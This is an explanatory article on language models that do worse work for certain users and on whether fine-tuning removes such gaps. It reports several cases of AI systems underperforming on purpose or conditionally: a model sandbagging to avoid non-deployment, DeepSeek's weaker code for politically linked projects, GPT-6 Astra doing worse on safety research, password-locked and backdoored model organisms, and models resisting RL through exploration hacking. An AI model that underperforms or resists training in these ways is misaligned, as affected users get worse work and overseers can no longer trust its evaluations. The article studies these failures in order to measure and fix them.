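# Fine-tuning as a remedy for language models that do worse work for certain users

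## What user-specific degradation is and what fine-tuning is meant to do about it

Identity-triggered degradation is a fault in which a language model does normal work for most users but worse work when the prompt (the text it receives as input) shows that the user belongs to a certain group or organisation. Developers often try to fix faults by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of the behaviour they want. Whether this fixes the degradation depends on what has gone wrong in the model and which examples they train it on.

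Suppose that a coding assistant solves 80% of a fixed set of programming tasks. When the same tasks arrive with a line stating that the user works for organisation X, it solves 68%. Both the organisation and the figures are invented. The difference between the two scores is the user gap. For a set of tasks $T$ and a line $c$ that reveals the user,

$$\text{gap}(c) = \text{score}(T) - \text{score}(T \text{ with } c) = 80 - 68 = 12 \text{ percentage points.}$$

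The tasks have to be the same for both groups, or the difference in scores could come from the tasks as well as the user. The 12-point gap means that staff at organisation X get a failed solution on 32 tasks in every 100, compared with 20 for everyone else, which is 60% more failures. Staff would find this hard to notice because they see only their own results.

The line $c$ is an identity cue, meaning anything in the prompt that shows who the user is or whom they work for. It can be a stated affiliation, a biography, a name, or a language or dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) separates explicit cues, where the prompt states the identity, from implicit ones, where the user's way of writing reveals it. The user doesn't have to type the cue. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, point out that assistants with memory or personalisation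 may add a user's background to the prompt as metadata. Their test prompts imitate this with wording such as "You are assisting a developer with this background: An Indian woman who ...", which describes the person being helped and does not ask the model to play her. A copyright notice at the top of a source file might be enough to link the user to organisation X.

The closest real case concerns the Chinese model DeepSeek. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, the US security firm CrowdStrike sent it nearly identical programming requests and got weaker code when the project had links to certain groups or regions. Those requests described the project more than the user, but an employee of a disfavoured organisation would also have received weaker code.

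### Having an ability and showing it

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability, or that it has the ability and does not show it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes these cases with informal definitions. A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it for some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. If the task is translating single French words into English, a prompt asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one containing a French–English dictionary is not. A capability is *hidden* from someone if there is a prompt that brings it out but that person does not know which prompt does so.

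Deleting the line about organisation X is clearly a reasonable change of prompt, since it adds no help with programming. By these definitions, the assistant possesses the ability to solve 80% of the tasks but fails to exhibit part of it when the cue is present. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar comparison as a practical rule. In its experiments, a model counted as underperforming only if some added phrase raised its score on a task by at least 10 percentage points without containing any information about how to solve the task.

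One of these terms fits the case oddly because it suggests that the model's ability is hidden. The developer sees the 80% score every time the usual tests run, but those tests don't show the shortfall for certain users.

The argument holds only if the task is the same. If organisation X's staff write their requests in a language the model handles badly, or use a programming language that was rare in its training data, the model may score low because it lacks an ability that a remedy would have to teach. The Decoder reports a similar suggestion about DeepSeek, that regions like Tibet may have fewer good programming sources for a model to learn from. That explanation is much less plausible when the requests differ only by a single line about the user's employer.

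Some evidence from inside a model suggests that the distinction is real. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) reports tests in which Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, answered the same questions under different user identities. Its accuracy changed with the identity. The researchers also used probes, which are small classifiers that predict something (here, factual information) from a model's internal activations. They concluded that the model's knowledge stayed comparable while the identity cue changed which answer it gave. This evidence comes from one model answering factual questions. Writing a working program takes many steps that depend on one another, so applying the finding to the coding assistant is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

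Methods meant to make a model show its full ability are called elicitation. Taylor and colleagues use the term whatever caused the underperformance, so a developer can try elicitation on the coding assistant before knowing why it underperforms.

Sandbagging, a narrower term, means performing below one's ability while keeping the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues trace the word to competitive sport, where a player holds back now for an advantage later, and many writers therefore reserve it for strategic underperformance. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment of this type. Researchers told a model that its goal was to advance mathematics, and that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model scored lower than it did without the warning about deployment, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform.

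The model in the organisation X case need not be underperforming strategically. Its two scores, 80 and 68, can establish only what Taylor and colleagues call *conditional underperformance*, which means that a model does worse under certain conditions than it is capable of doing. They treat this as an imperfect stand-in for strategic underperformance.

### What supervised fine-tuning does

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the most widely adopted approach to elicitation. SFT trains a model further to reproduce given answers to given prompts. One prompt together with one good answer is a demonstration. The training runs like this:

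1. Somebody supplies a demonstration, for instance a request for a function that returns the $n$-th prime number, with a correct and well-written function as the target answer.
2. The training program feeds the model the prompt and the target answer, and at each position records the probability that the model gives to the next token of that answer. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.)
3. It turns each probability into a penalty, the negative logarithm. A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 costs about 0.1, and one to which it gave 0.01 costs about 4.6. The sum over the whole answer is the loss.
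4. It calculates how each of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, affects the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Then it takes the next demonstration or batch of them.

These steps amount to one formula, which *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) gives in an equivalent form. With $\theta$ for the weights, $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the target answer, SFT looks for weights that make this quantity small:

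$$\text{loss}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)\text{ in }\mathcal{D}}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{1}{p_t}$$

Here $p_t$, from step 2, is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to $y_t$ after reading the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer. The logarithm of $1/p_t$ is the penalty from step 3, and the formula takes the average over the $N$ demonstrations in $\mathcal{D}$. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that this method is the same next-token prediction that first produced the model, applied to different text. Greenblatt and colleagues compute the loss only on the answer, so that training does not also push the model towards producing the prompts. They also keep the steps tiny, with a learning rate (the factor that scales each shift of the weights) of $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ for tasks that call for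 a written answer.

The formula has no term for treating users alike or for any prompt outside $\mathcal{D}$. If training on one set of prompts changes the output on another, it does so because the model uses the same weights for all prompts. Experiments are needed to find out how far such a change extends.

So the contents of $\mathcal{D}$ matter a good deal. *Ordinary demonstrations* have prompts without an identity cue, while *cued demonstrations* pair prompts that contain the cue with answers of full quality. A developer who collects solved programming tasks will almost always end up with ordinary demonstrations, because there is no reason to name an employer in a request for a sorting function, and a developer who hasn't yet found the gap wouldn't know which name to include.

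SFT can also raise a score simply by improving the model. Benign uplift is a rise in score after fine-tuning in a model that had no hidden ability, and Taylor and colleagues observed it in some of the models they built as harmless controls. If fine-tuning took the coding assistant from 80% to 84% for most users and from 68% to 72% for organisation X, the staff at X would have a better tool, but the gap would still be 12 points.

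### Two shapes of trigger

Greenblatt and colleagues motivate their work with a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. They offer it as an example of a model that has a capability but does not exhibit it. Too few natural failures of this kind are known for a systematic study, so they built model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a bad behaviour in order to study it.

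Theirs is the password-locked model, which performs poorly unless a password is in the prompt. To make one, they train a model on two sets of examples at once. Write $y^{\text{weak}}$ for an answer from a much weaker model, $y^{\text{strong}}$ for an answer from a strong one, and $\text{pwd}$ for the password:

$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x,\ y^{\text{weak}})\} \cup \{(\text{pwd} + x + \text{pwd},\ y^{\text{strong}})\}$$

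The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which doesn't help with any particular problem. The resulting model can do strong work but does weak work for anyone who leaves that sentence out.

A backdoor is a trained behaviour that appears only when a trigger is in the prompt. People usually worry that an attacker has planted it by tampering with the training data. In Hubinger and colleagues' 2024 experiments, a sleeper agent is a model that researchers have given a harmful backdoor to test whether safety training removes it. Greenblatt and colleagues contrast a sleeper agent's trigger with their password, which brings out abilities that an auditor wants to see rather than behaviour that the developer wants gone.

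| Model | Trigger | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked model | Password | Weak work | Strong work |
| Backdoored model | Phrase or other signal | Normal behaviour | Bad behaviour |
| Coding assistant with identity-triggered degradation | Identity cue (organisation X) | Normal work (80%) | Weaker work (68%) |

The coding assistant is structured like the backdoored model, but it is easy to mistake for a password-locked one because its bad behaviour is poor work, which password-locked models are known for. Taylor and colleagues describe password-locking as one form of conditional underperformance and *backdoor-triggered underperformance*, where a model underperforms only when a hidden trigger is present, as another. The second description fits the organisation X case, except that an identity cue is visible to anyone who looks for it, and the response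 to it may have arisen without anyone planting it.

OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, did worse on coding tasks that looked like AI safety research, and this seems to have been unplanned. OpenAI published the comparison in November 2026. Astra met about 16% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the tasks looked like research on AI capabilities and about 10% when they looked like safety research, according to the report as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The two versions had the same technical content but differed in things like variable names, comments and documentation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically hiding its ability, and thought excessive caution was the simplest explanation. Because the trigger was the subject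 of the task rather than the user's identity, this case is related to user-specific degradation but isn't an example of it.

One could object that the two shapes are the same thing with the labels swapped. To build a model organism of the coding assistant, one would train on

$$\{(x,\ y^{\text{strong}})\} \cup \{(c + x,\ y^{\text{weak}})\}$$

which is the locking recipe with the weak and strong answers exchanged and the cue in the password's place. As algebra this is right. The difference lies in where an ordinary prompt falls. Greenblatt and colleagues put a wrong password into 80% of the weak examples, so that weak work became the response to practically everything except one sentence, and a developer who fine-tunes such a model without the password is training on prompts where the fault is active. With the coding assistant, good work is the response to practically everything, and the fault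 is active only on prompts that an ordinary demonstration, by definition, does not contain.

This affects how much reassurance existing experiments can offer, because the best-known success of fine-tuning as elicitation belongs to the first row of the table. In that case, a handful of good demonstrations often unlocked a password-locked model. For the assistant, it is an open question whether training on ordinary demonstrations changes what the model does for the affected users. A developer could fine-tune it on a few hundred programming tasks with excellent answers and no mention of an employer, then check whether the 12-point gap remains when staff at organisation X send their usual requests, including the line about where they work.

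## Measuring the gap between users and finding its source

Before training anything, the developer of the coding assistant has to find out whether the line about organisation X causes the 12-point gap, and which part of the product the gap comes from. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it would be wasted on a gap caused by, for example, an instruction left in the product's settings.

### The paired test

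A paired test runs each task twice, once with the identity cue and once without. Everything else stays fixed, including the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places ahead of the user's request), the grading, and the settings that control randomness.

The two versions still differ in more than identity, because the cued prompt is longer and opens with a sentence about a person. A third version deals with this by putting a neutral cue of equal length in the same place. If the cue is "I work for organisation X", the neutral cue could name an invented firm in the same trade. Suppose the assistant solves 78% of the tasks with the neutral cue $n$. The user gap then splits into two parts:

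$$\text{gap}(c) = \underbrace{\text{score}(T) - \text{score}(T \text{ with } n)}_{80-78\,=\,2} + \underbrace{\text{score}(T \text{ with } n) - \text{score}(T \text{ with } c)}_{78-68\,=\,10}$$

Naming organisation X accounts for ten points, and having any extra line accounts for two. No single line is perfectly neutral, so it's safer to use several, along with several wordings of the real cue. The grader shouldn't see the cue. Hiding it is easy when a program runs the code and checks the output, but harder when a person or another model judges quality and the organisation's name appears in the answer.

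### McNemar's test

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a working program on one run and a broken one on the next. Some tasks would therefore change from solved to failed, or the reverse, even if the cue had no effect. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, checks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other by more than chance would explain.

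Suppose the developer runs 400 tasks, with these results:

| | Solved with the cue | Failed with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without the cue | 256 | 64 |
| Failed without the cue | 16 | 64 |

The assistant solved 320 tasks without the cue (80%) and 272 with it (68%). The 256 tasks it solved both times and the 64 it failed both times give no information about whether it does better with or without the cue. Of the remaining 80 tasks, it solved $b = 64$ only without the cue and $c' = 16$ only with it.

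If the cue made no difference, each of these 80 tasks would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The expected value of $b$ would be $(b+c')/2 = 40$, with a variance of $(b+c')/4 = 20$. The test squares the distance between the observed and expected values and divides by the variance:

$$\frac{\left(b - \frac{b+c'}{2}\right)^2}{\frac{b+c'}{4}} = \frac{(b-c')^2}{b+c'} = \frac{(64-16)^2}{80} = 28.8$$

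If there were no real effect, this statistic would exceed 3.84, the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one time in twenty. It would reach 28.8 less than once in ten million times. The size of the gap is less certain than its existence, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 16 points.

An ordinary chi-square test, which compares only the totals of 320 and 272, gives a statistic of 15.0 for the same data. That's still convincing, but with fewer tasks the information this test ignores can matter. The number of tasks can also matter. If the assistant solved 8 of 50 tasks only without the cue and 2 only with it, the gap would again be 12 points, but McNemar's statistic would be 3.6, just short of the threshold.

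Running each of the 400 tasks five times gives a steadier score for each task, but the 2,000 results aren't independent, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The developer should therefore combine the five runs for each task before testing the difference. The same applies to the comparison between organisation X and the neutral cue, and to a second measurement after training.

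### What tests of real models have found

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) reported the best-known measurements in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They placed short first-person biographies before multiple-choice questions and varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. They used 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. They ran each experiment four times, with the question without a biography as the control.

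In one experiment they wrote pairs of biographies that differed only in education, keeping the hobbies and other details the same. These are the percentages of correct answers on SciQ:

| Model | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
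| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude 3 Opus scored 25.5 points lower for the less educated Iranian user than for the educated one. Both prompts included the same kind of biography, so extra text can't explain the drop. For an American user, the same change in education lowered the score by only 2.4 points, so the two traits together had a much larger effect than either alone. GPT-4 showed no significant difference in this experiment, but its SciQ score fell by two or three points in another experiment that used different biographies of less educated users.

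Llama 3's results show why a neutral cue matters. Its score fell by 21 points when the biography described a highly educated American, a larger fall than for a less educated American. But when Poole-Dayan and colleagues adapted biographies from those of real PhD students, Llama 3 scored 89.1% for the American man and 90.2% for the American woman, slightly above the control. Scores differed by about 22 points between descriptions of much the same kind of person, so the wording of a biography can matter as much as the group it describes. A tester who compared only the first biography with the bare question might conclude that the model disfavours educated Americans.

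All three models scored significantly lower on TruthfulQA when the question came with a biography of a non-native English speaker than when it came alone. Significance was assessed with chi-square tests. Because only one condition included a biography, this comparison is less able than the matched pairs to separate the effect of English proficiency from the effect of added text.

Some of Claude's shortfall came from refusals. It declined to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. In some cases it said it couldn't give a confident answer because of the background the user had shared, then answered the same question correctly for an educated user. By the earlier definitions, it had the ability but did not exhibit it. A tester should count refusals separately from wrong answers, since a user can see a refusal and go elsewhere.

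Poole-Dayan and colleagues first posted their study in June 2024, and the models in it are several generations old. The study is good evidence that gaps between users can arise in widely used models without anyone intending them, but developers can't use it to determine how large the gap is in a current model.

The form of the cue matters too. *Dialect vs Demographics* gave two open-weight models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, 2,219 prompts, each an unfinished sentence to complete. Three of its six conditions opened with a stated identity, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive; I need help with this". Two others put the instruction into African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, and the last used standard English with no biography. The paper's statistical model included a term for the difficulty of each prompt, which preserves the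 pairing across more than two conditions.

Only Gemma refused any requests. Stating that the user was Black raised its refusal rate by 7.5 percentage points compared with stating that he was White. Dialect brought no similar penalty, and the researchers describe dialect as a "jailbreak" that gets past the model's safety behaviour. The raw counts suggest a less dramatic reading. Nearly all the refusals were soft, such as asking the user for the full prompt. The stated Black profile received 630 of these, AAVE 116, Singlish 16, and standard English without a biography 95. The stated White and Singaporean profiles received the other 848, an average of 424 each, which is more than four times the count for standard English without a biography.

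So most of the increase appeared whatever identity the user stated. The extra sentence may have made an unfinished prompt look like a request with something missing. The 7.5 points that depend on race are still large enough to matter. Answer quality differed much less. On a measure of similarity to a Wikipedia text, the stated Black and Singaporean profiles scored less than 0.01 below the White one. Tests for organisation X should cover each form the cue can take, because a stated employer and a copyright notice in a source file may produce different gaps.

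Accuracy scores can also fail to show the damage. In one set of experiments, researchers rewrote 494 medical questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that awards points for things a good answer should include. They made two versions of each question, both asking for the same advice. In one pair, the user noticed a relative's symptoms while sorting either fake charity receipts or pledge receipts for a genuine charity drive. The innocent version served as a matched neutral cue. The researchers excluded pairs in which the model refused or focused mainly on ethics.

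The models scored lower when the user seemed malicious because their answers covered fewer points. When answers to the same question contradicted each other, the one given to the seemingly malicious user was no less likely to be right. The effects were small and not entirely consistent, and HealthBench is known to favour longer answers. Small experiments on writing code to train statistical models found no difference. But a coding assistant could still write programs that run while leaving out error handling or tests for certain users. A pass-or-fail score wouldn't detect this, so the developer also needs to measure completeness.

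### Weaker code from DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes how the firm tested DeepSeek-R1, a large model released in January 2025, on 50 coding tasks. In the system prompt, the testers told the model it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and they extended this sentence with phrases such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They combined each task with 121 settings and sent each prompt five times, producing 30,250 responses per model.

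Without any trigger words, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's responses contained vulnerable code. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%. References to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and to the Uyghurs also led to significantly less secure code. The model refused 45% of requests involving Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the program in detail in its reasoning.

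A language model graded the code. A human checked 85 of the responses, and the model had identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on that sample. That accuracy is reasonable for estimating an overall rate, but the errors could distort an 8-point difference between conditions if they were more common in one than the other.

CrowdStrike also tested 121 settings, so about six would pass the usual significance threshold by chance even if none had any effect. It doesn't name its statistical test or mention correcting for the number of comparisons. One setting with 50 tasks and five runs yields only 250 responses, so the Tibet figure alone is fairly weak evidence. The pattern across several politically related names is stronger evidence, since chance would be unlikely to pick out those names in particular. However, the researchers who ran the malicious-framing experiments failed to reproduce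 the DeepSeek result, and they report that a second group also failed. The finding is best treated as a serious but unconfirmed warning.

### Weights, system prompt or added layer

Any of several parts of an AI product could produce the same 12-point gap. The developer's system prompt may contain an instruction that affects certain users. The model's weights may cause it to produce weaker work in response to a cue. The provider may also add a layer around the model, such as a classifier that inspects each request and sends some to a different model.

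The developer can separate them by repeating the paired test with parts of the system removed. In the simplest case, where the whole gap has one cause, the results would look like this:

| What the developer tests | Gap if the cause is in the weights | Gap if it is in the system prompt | Gap if it is in an added layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full product | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| The product without its system prompt | 12 | 0 | 12 |
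| The weights alone | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Real results may be less tidy, because causes can combine and removing a system prompt can change performance for everyone.

CrowdStrike ran the open-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 directly, to exclude any filters in DeepSeek's app or programming interface (API). If the effect is real, it therefore comes from the weights. The trigger words were in the system prompt, but they only identified the client and included no instruction to write worse code. CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's positions may have accidentally given it negative associations with certain names, but says it lacks the information to establish the cause.

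Claude Fable 5 is an example of a model limited by a layer added around its weights. Anthropic released it in June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the two have the same weights. Fable 5, the version for general use, has extra safeguards. When its classifiers detect a cybersecurity task, they pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Fable 5's performance on these tasks is similar to that of Opus 4.8. Where the classifiers don't trigger, its scores are broadly comparable to those of Mythos 5. Because the weights are identical, the difference on cybersecurity must come from the added safeguards.

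One of Fable 5's safeguards originally made the model less effective at helping with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure used to train large models. Users would still get an answer, with no sign that it had been weakened. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the 319-page system card. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers protested within hours, some calling it sabotage, and Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible.

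In an explanation that Willison (2026) reproduces on his weblog, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because people can probe it, while an invisible one could be narrower and ready sooner. The company called this the wrong trade-off. In its apps, the revised system sends flagged requests to an Opus model and notifies the user. Through the API, it blocks them by default and returns a reason.

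The trigger was the kind of work, not the user's identity. A university asking for help with a large training system would presumably have met the same limit as a rival AI company. Anthropic did openly distinguish between users in one way, by offering Mythos 5 only to a small number of vetted partners. But a provider could attach the same sort of layer to an account name or a stated employer, and the affected users would see only weaker work.

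Fine-tuning the main weights can't be expected to remove such a limit. Write $f_\theta$ for the model with weights $\theta$, $f_\phi$ for the fallback model, and $g(x)$ for a classifier that outputs 1 when it flags a request $x$. The product's answer is

$$\text{answer}(x) = \begin{cases} f_\theta(x) & \text{if } g(x) = 0 \\ f_\phi(x) & \text{if } g(x) = 1 \end{cases}$$

Fine-tuning changes $\theta$, but the answer to a flagged request doesn't depend on $\theta$, so even perfect training would leave that answer unchanged. If the developer trains and tests $f_\theta$ directly, the classifier never runs, and the developer may find no gap even though staff at organisation X still receive answers from $f_\phi$. The developer therefore also has to test the product as those staff use it.

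The original Fable 5 limits were less clear-cut because the same model still wrote the answer. The first version of the system card, in the passage Willison quotes, listed three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text before the model receives it. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to the model's internal activations to push its output in some direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, which a provider can store separately and switch on only for certain requests. These needn't be the weights that a later round of fine-tuning changes.

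With these methods, new training on the main weights might change the weakened answers, since $\theta$ still contributes to them. A provider could train the model with the limit switched on until it did good work, but switching the limit off would be far simpler. A customer who fine-tunes the model can do neither unless the provider allows it, and may not know the limit exists.

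## What fine-tuning recovers when a model hides its ability by default

If a gap does come from the weights, the best reason to expect fine-tuning to close it is that Greenblatt and colleagues easily unlocked their password-locked models. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, Krasheninnikov (2024), a member of the team, took this as a reason to worry slightly less about sandbagging.

The idea of a password-locked model came from an earlier post by a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Password-locked models* describes two uses for such models: testing evaluations on models that "aren't trying", and finding out how well an organisation could hide what its models can do. Both are possible because researchers can add the password to measure the hidden ability, then remove it to see how much of that ability a training method recovers.

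### Building and testing a locked model

For the programming task, the procedure ran like this:

1. The researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B-Coder, an open-weight model with seven billion weights, on solutions by GPT-4. This gave them a source of strong answers.
2. They fine-tuned the much smaller Pythia-1B on those strong answers, so that it would at least attempt the problems. It mostly failed, which made it a source of weak answers.
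3. They went back to the original DeepSeek model and trained it on the locking data, with strong answers after the password and weak answers otherwise.
4. They fine-tuned the locked model on good demonstrations without the password, and tested it without the password on new problems.

The other tasks followed the same plan with different models:

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak answers from | Strong answers from | Demonstrations used to unlock |
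|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 3,837 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | The same model after SFT | GPT-4's solutions |
| MATH | 12,500 | DeepSeek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | The same model, unlocked | GPT-4's solutions |
| Code critiques | 3,726 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | The same model after SFT and reinforcement learning | GPT-4's critiques |
| MMLU | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | The answer key | The answer key |

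The coding problems were ones GPT-4 could solve, and a program counted as correct if it produced the right output within half a second. MATH contains competition problems that need written reasoning. For the critiques, GPT-4 put a mistake into a working program and explained it, and the locked model then had to explain the same mistake. A critique passed if it scored high enough on a numerical measure of similarity to GPT-4's explanation, which is a rougher test than running code. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions, which the model answered without any reasoning.

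Greenblatt and colleagues split each set of problems into four parts: 10% to train the weak model, 40% to lock the strong one, 30% to try to unlock it and 20% to test the result. A locked model therefore couldn't score well by remembering problems from an earlier stage.

Greenblatt and colleagues also checked on MATH that the password lock wasn't easy to bypass. They put up to ten worked examples in the prompt, tried paraphrases of the password, and asked the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". None of these raised the score, which rose only with text very close to the real password.

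### Training on good answers

On MATH, the locked model solved about 3% of the problems without the password. After fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations, it solved roughly 45%, about as many as with the password. Eight demonstrations were enough to recover most of the performance, according to Krasheninnikov. On the tasks with long answers, Greenblatt and colleagues found that a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance.

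"A single demonstration" describes how many answers somebody had to write, and the amount of training was larger. With fewer than 256 demonstrations, the researchers tried three training lengths. For $k$ demonstrations, the number of passes through the set was

$$\frac{256}{k},\quad \frac{512}{k}\quad \text{or}\quad \frac{1024}{k}.$$

With $k = 1$, the model trained on the same solution at least 256 times. The researchers then kept the training length that gave the best test score, averaged over three runs. This slightly inflates the method's results. A developer copying it would also need a good number of problems that can be graded automatically, even if only one of them had a solution to train on.

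So little training is presumably enough because the model can already do both strong and weak work, and fine-tuning only has to make it do strong work without the password. *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs* (Roger, 2025) compares this with safety training, where a model that refuses harmful requests however users word them may comply after fine-tuning on just ten harmful examples.

Recovering performance on MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, more than on tasks with worked solutions. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because the correct choice among four options carries at most $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of information, while training can correct the model at each of the many tokens in a worked solution. They add that long answers are harder to memorise. They also used a learning rate ten times lower for MMLU, which may account for part of the difference.

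The quality of the answers mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked model scored higher than Llama-7B but often far below its own score with the password, and more demonstrations of the same kind didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues think the locked model may have scored higher than Llama-7B because it couldn't copy all of Llama-7B's errors. They point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The Llama-7B result weakens the conclusions anyone can draw from such a test.

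The score on code critiques stayed below the ceiling apparently because the locked model couldn't imitate GPT-4's critiques well, although they were good. Replacing them with critiques from the strong version of the same model brought the score very close to the ceiling. A useful demonstration therefore has to be both correct and something the model can imitate.

The developer of the coding assistant can get good training examples from the assistant itself. When the line about organisation X is absent, the assistant writes correct programs for 80% of the tasks, and automatic tests can identify them. These programs are of full quality, and the assistant can certainly imitate them.

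As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's answers. A locked model already gives such answers when the password is missing, so its score should not have changed, but it rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Some of the recovery may therefore come from further training disturbing the lock, whatever the answers contain. The effect was small compared with that of good demonstrations, and it was strongest when training lasted four times as long. Even so, a small rise after fine-tuning is poor evidence that the demonstrations were good.

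### Training on scores alone

Sometimes nobody can write good demonstrations, but a program can still check whether an answer is right. Developers can then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Greenblatt and colleagues scored correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0.

Expert iteration was the simplest method the researchers used. In each round, the locked model answered 640 problems without the password. A program selected the 64 best answers, breaking ties at random, and the researchers trained the model on them with supervised fine-tuning. They ran 50 rounds, which produced 32,000 answers in all.

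They also used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers to the same problem. If $y^+$ is the correct answer and $y^-$ the wrong one, training looks for weights that make this loss small:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to an answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave at the start, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from $\pi_0$ to $\pi$. The loss falls as the correct answer gains probability relative to the wrong one. In the iterated version, the model wrote new pairs for 1,100 problems in each of 12 rounds.

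Both methods depend on the locked model sometimes being right. Let $p$ be the chance that one of its answers is correct. A round of expert iteration yields about $640p$ correct answers, and a pair is of use to DPO, because its two scores differ, with probability $2p(1-p)$. Here is what that means for different locked models:

| Chance of a correct answer | Correct answers among the 64 kept by expert iteration | Useful DPO pairs out of 1,100 |
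|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64 | 352 |
| 3% | about 19 | about 64 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 3%, about 45 of the 64 answers the model trains on are wrong. At zero, all of them are wrong, and the scores don't indicate which direction training should take.

In the experiments, expert iteration and iterated DPO recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques, as long as the weak answers were good enough. RL did worse on MATH when the weak answers came from Pythia-1B, which is very bad at mathematics. It failed when the researchers had trained the locked model to produce random tokens.

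SFT on 16 answers of middling quality before RL often helped the model reach a high score in fewer steps, because it then had some correct answers to build on. Replacing the 0-or-1 score with a finer one also sped up training, but on code it eventually made the programs worse. The finer score was GPT-3.5's rating of each program, and the highest-rated programs didn't always work.

The developer of the coding assistant will probably have enough correct answers. The assistant still solves 68% of the tasks when the prompt includes the line about organisation X, so 640 such prompts would yield about 435 correct programs. However, a model might hold back its better attempts during RL. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that resisted RL in this way, but SFT on good examples quickly restored their performance.

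### Models that never worked without the lock

All the locked models so far started as ordinary models and acquired the lock through brief fine-tuning. Earlier research suggested that fine-tuning tends to make superficial changes that are easy to undo. If so, these locks may have been easier to remove than a fault a model picked up during its original training.

Greenblatt and colleagues used a toy task small enough to train models from scratch. It has 32 simple functions, each of which turns four digits into four other digits. For example, given the names of two functions and the digits 1 6 1 8, the model has to write the first function's output, 0 9 0 7, and then the result of applying the second function to that output, 0 0 7 9. To create the weak answers, the researchers replaced half of the functions with ones that leave the digits unchanged.

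Some small models were trained on the locking data from the start. Others first learned the task properly and were then locked by fine-tuning, as in the main experiment. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same score. Among the models locked later, those trained on more locking data were harder to unlock.

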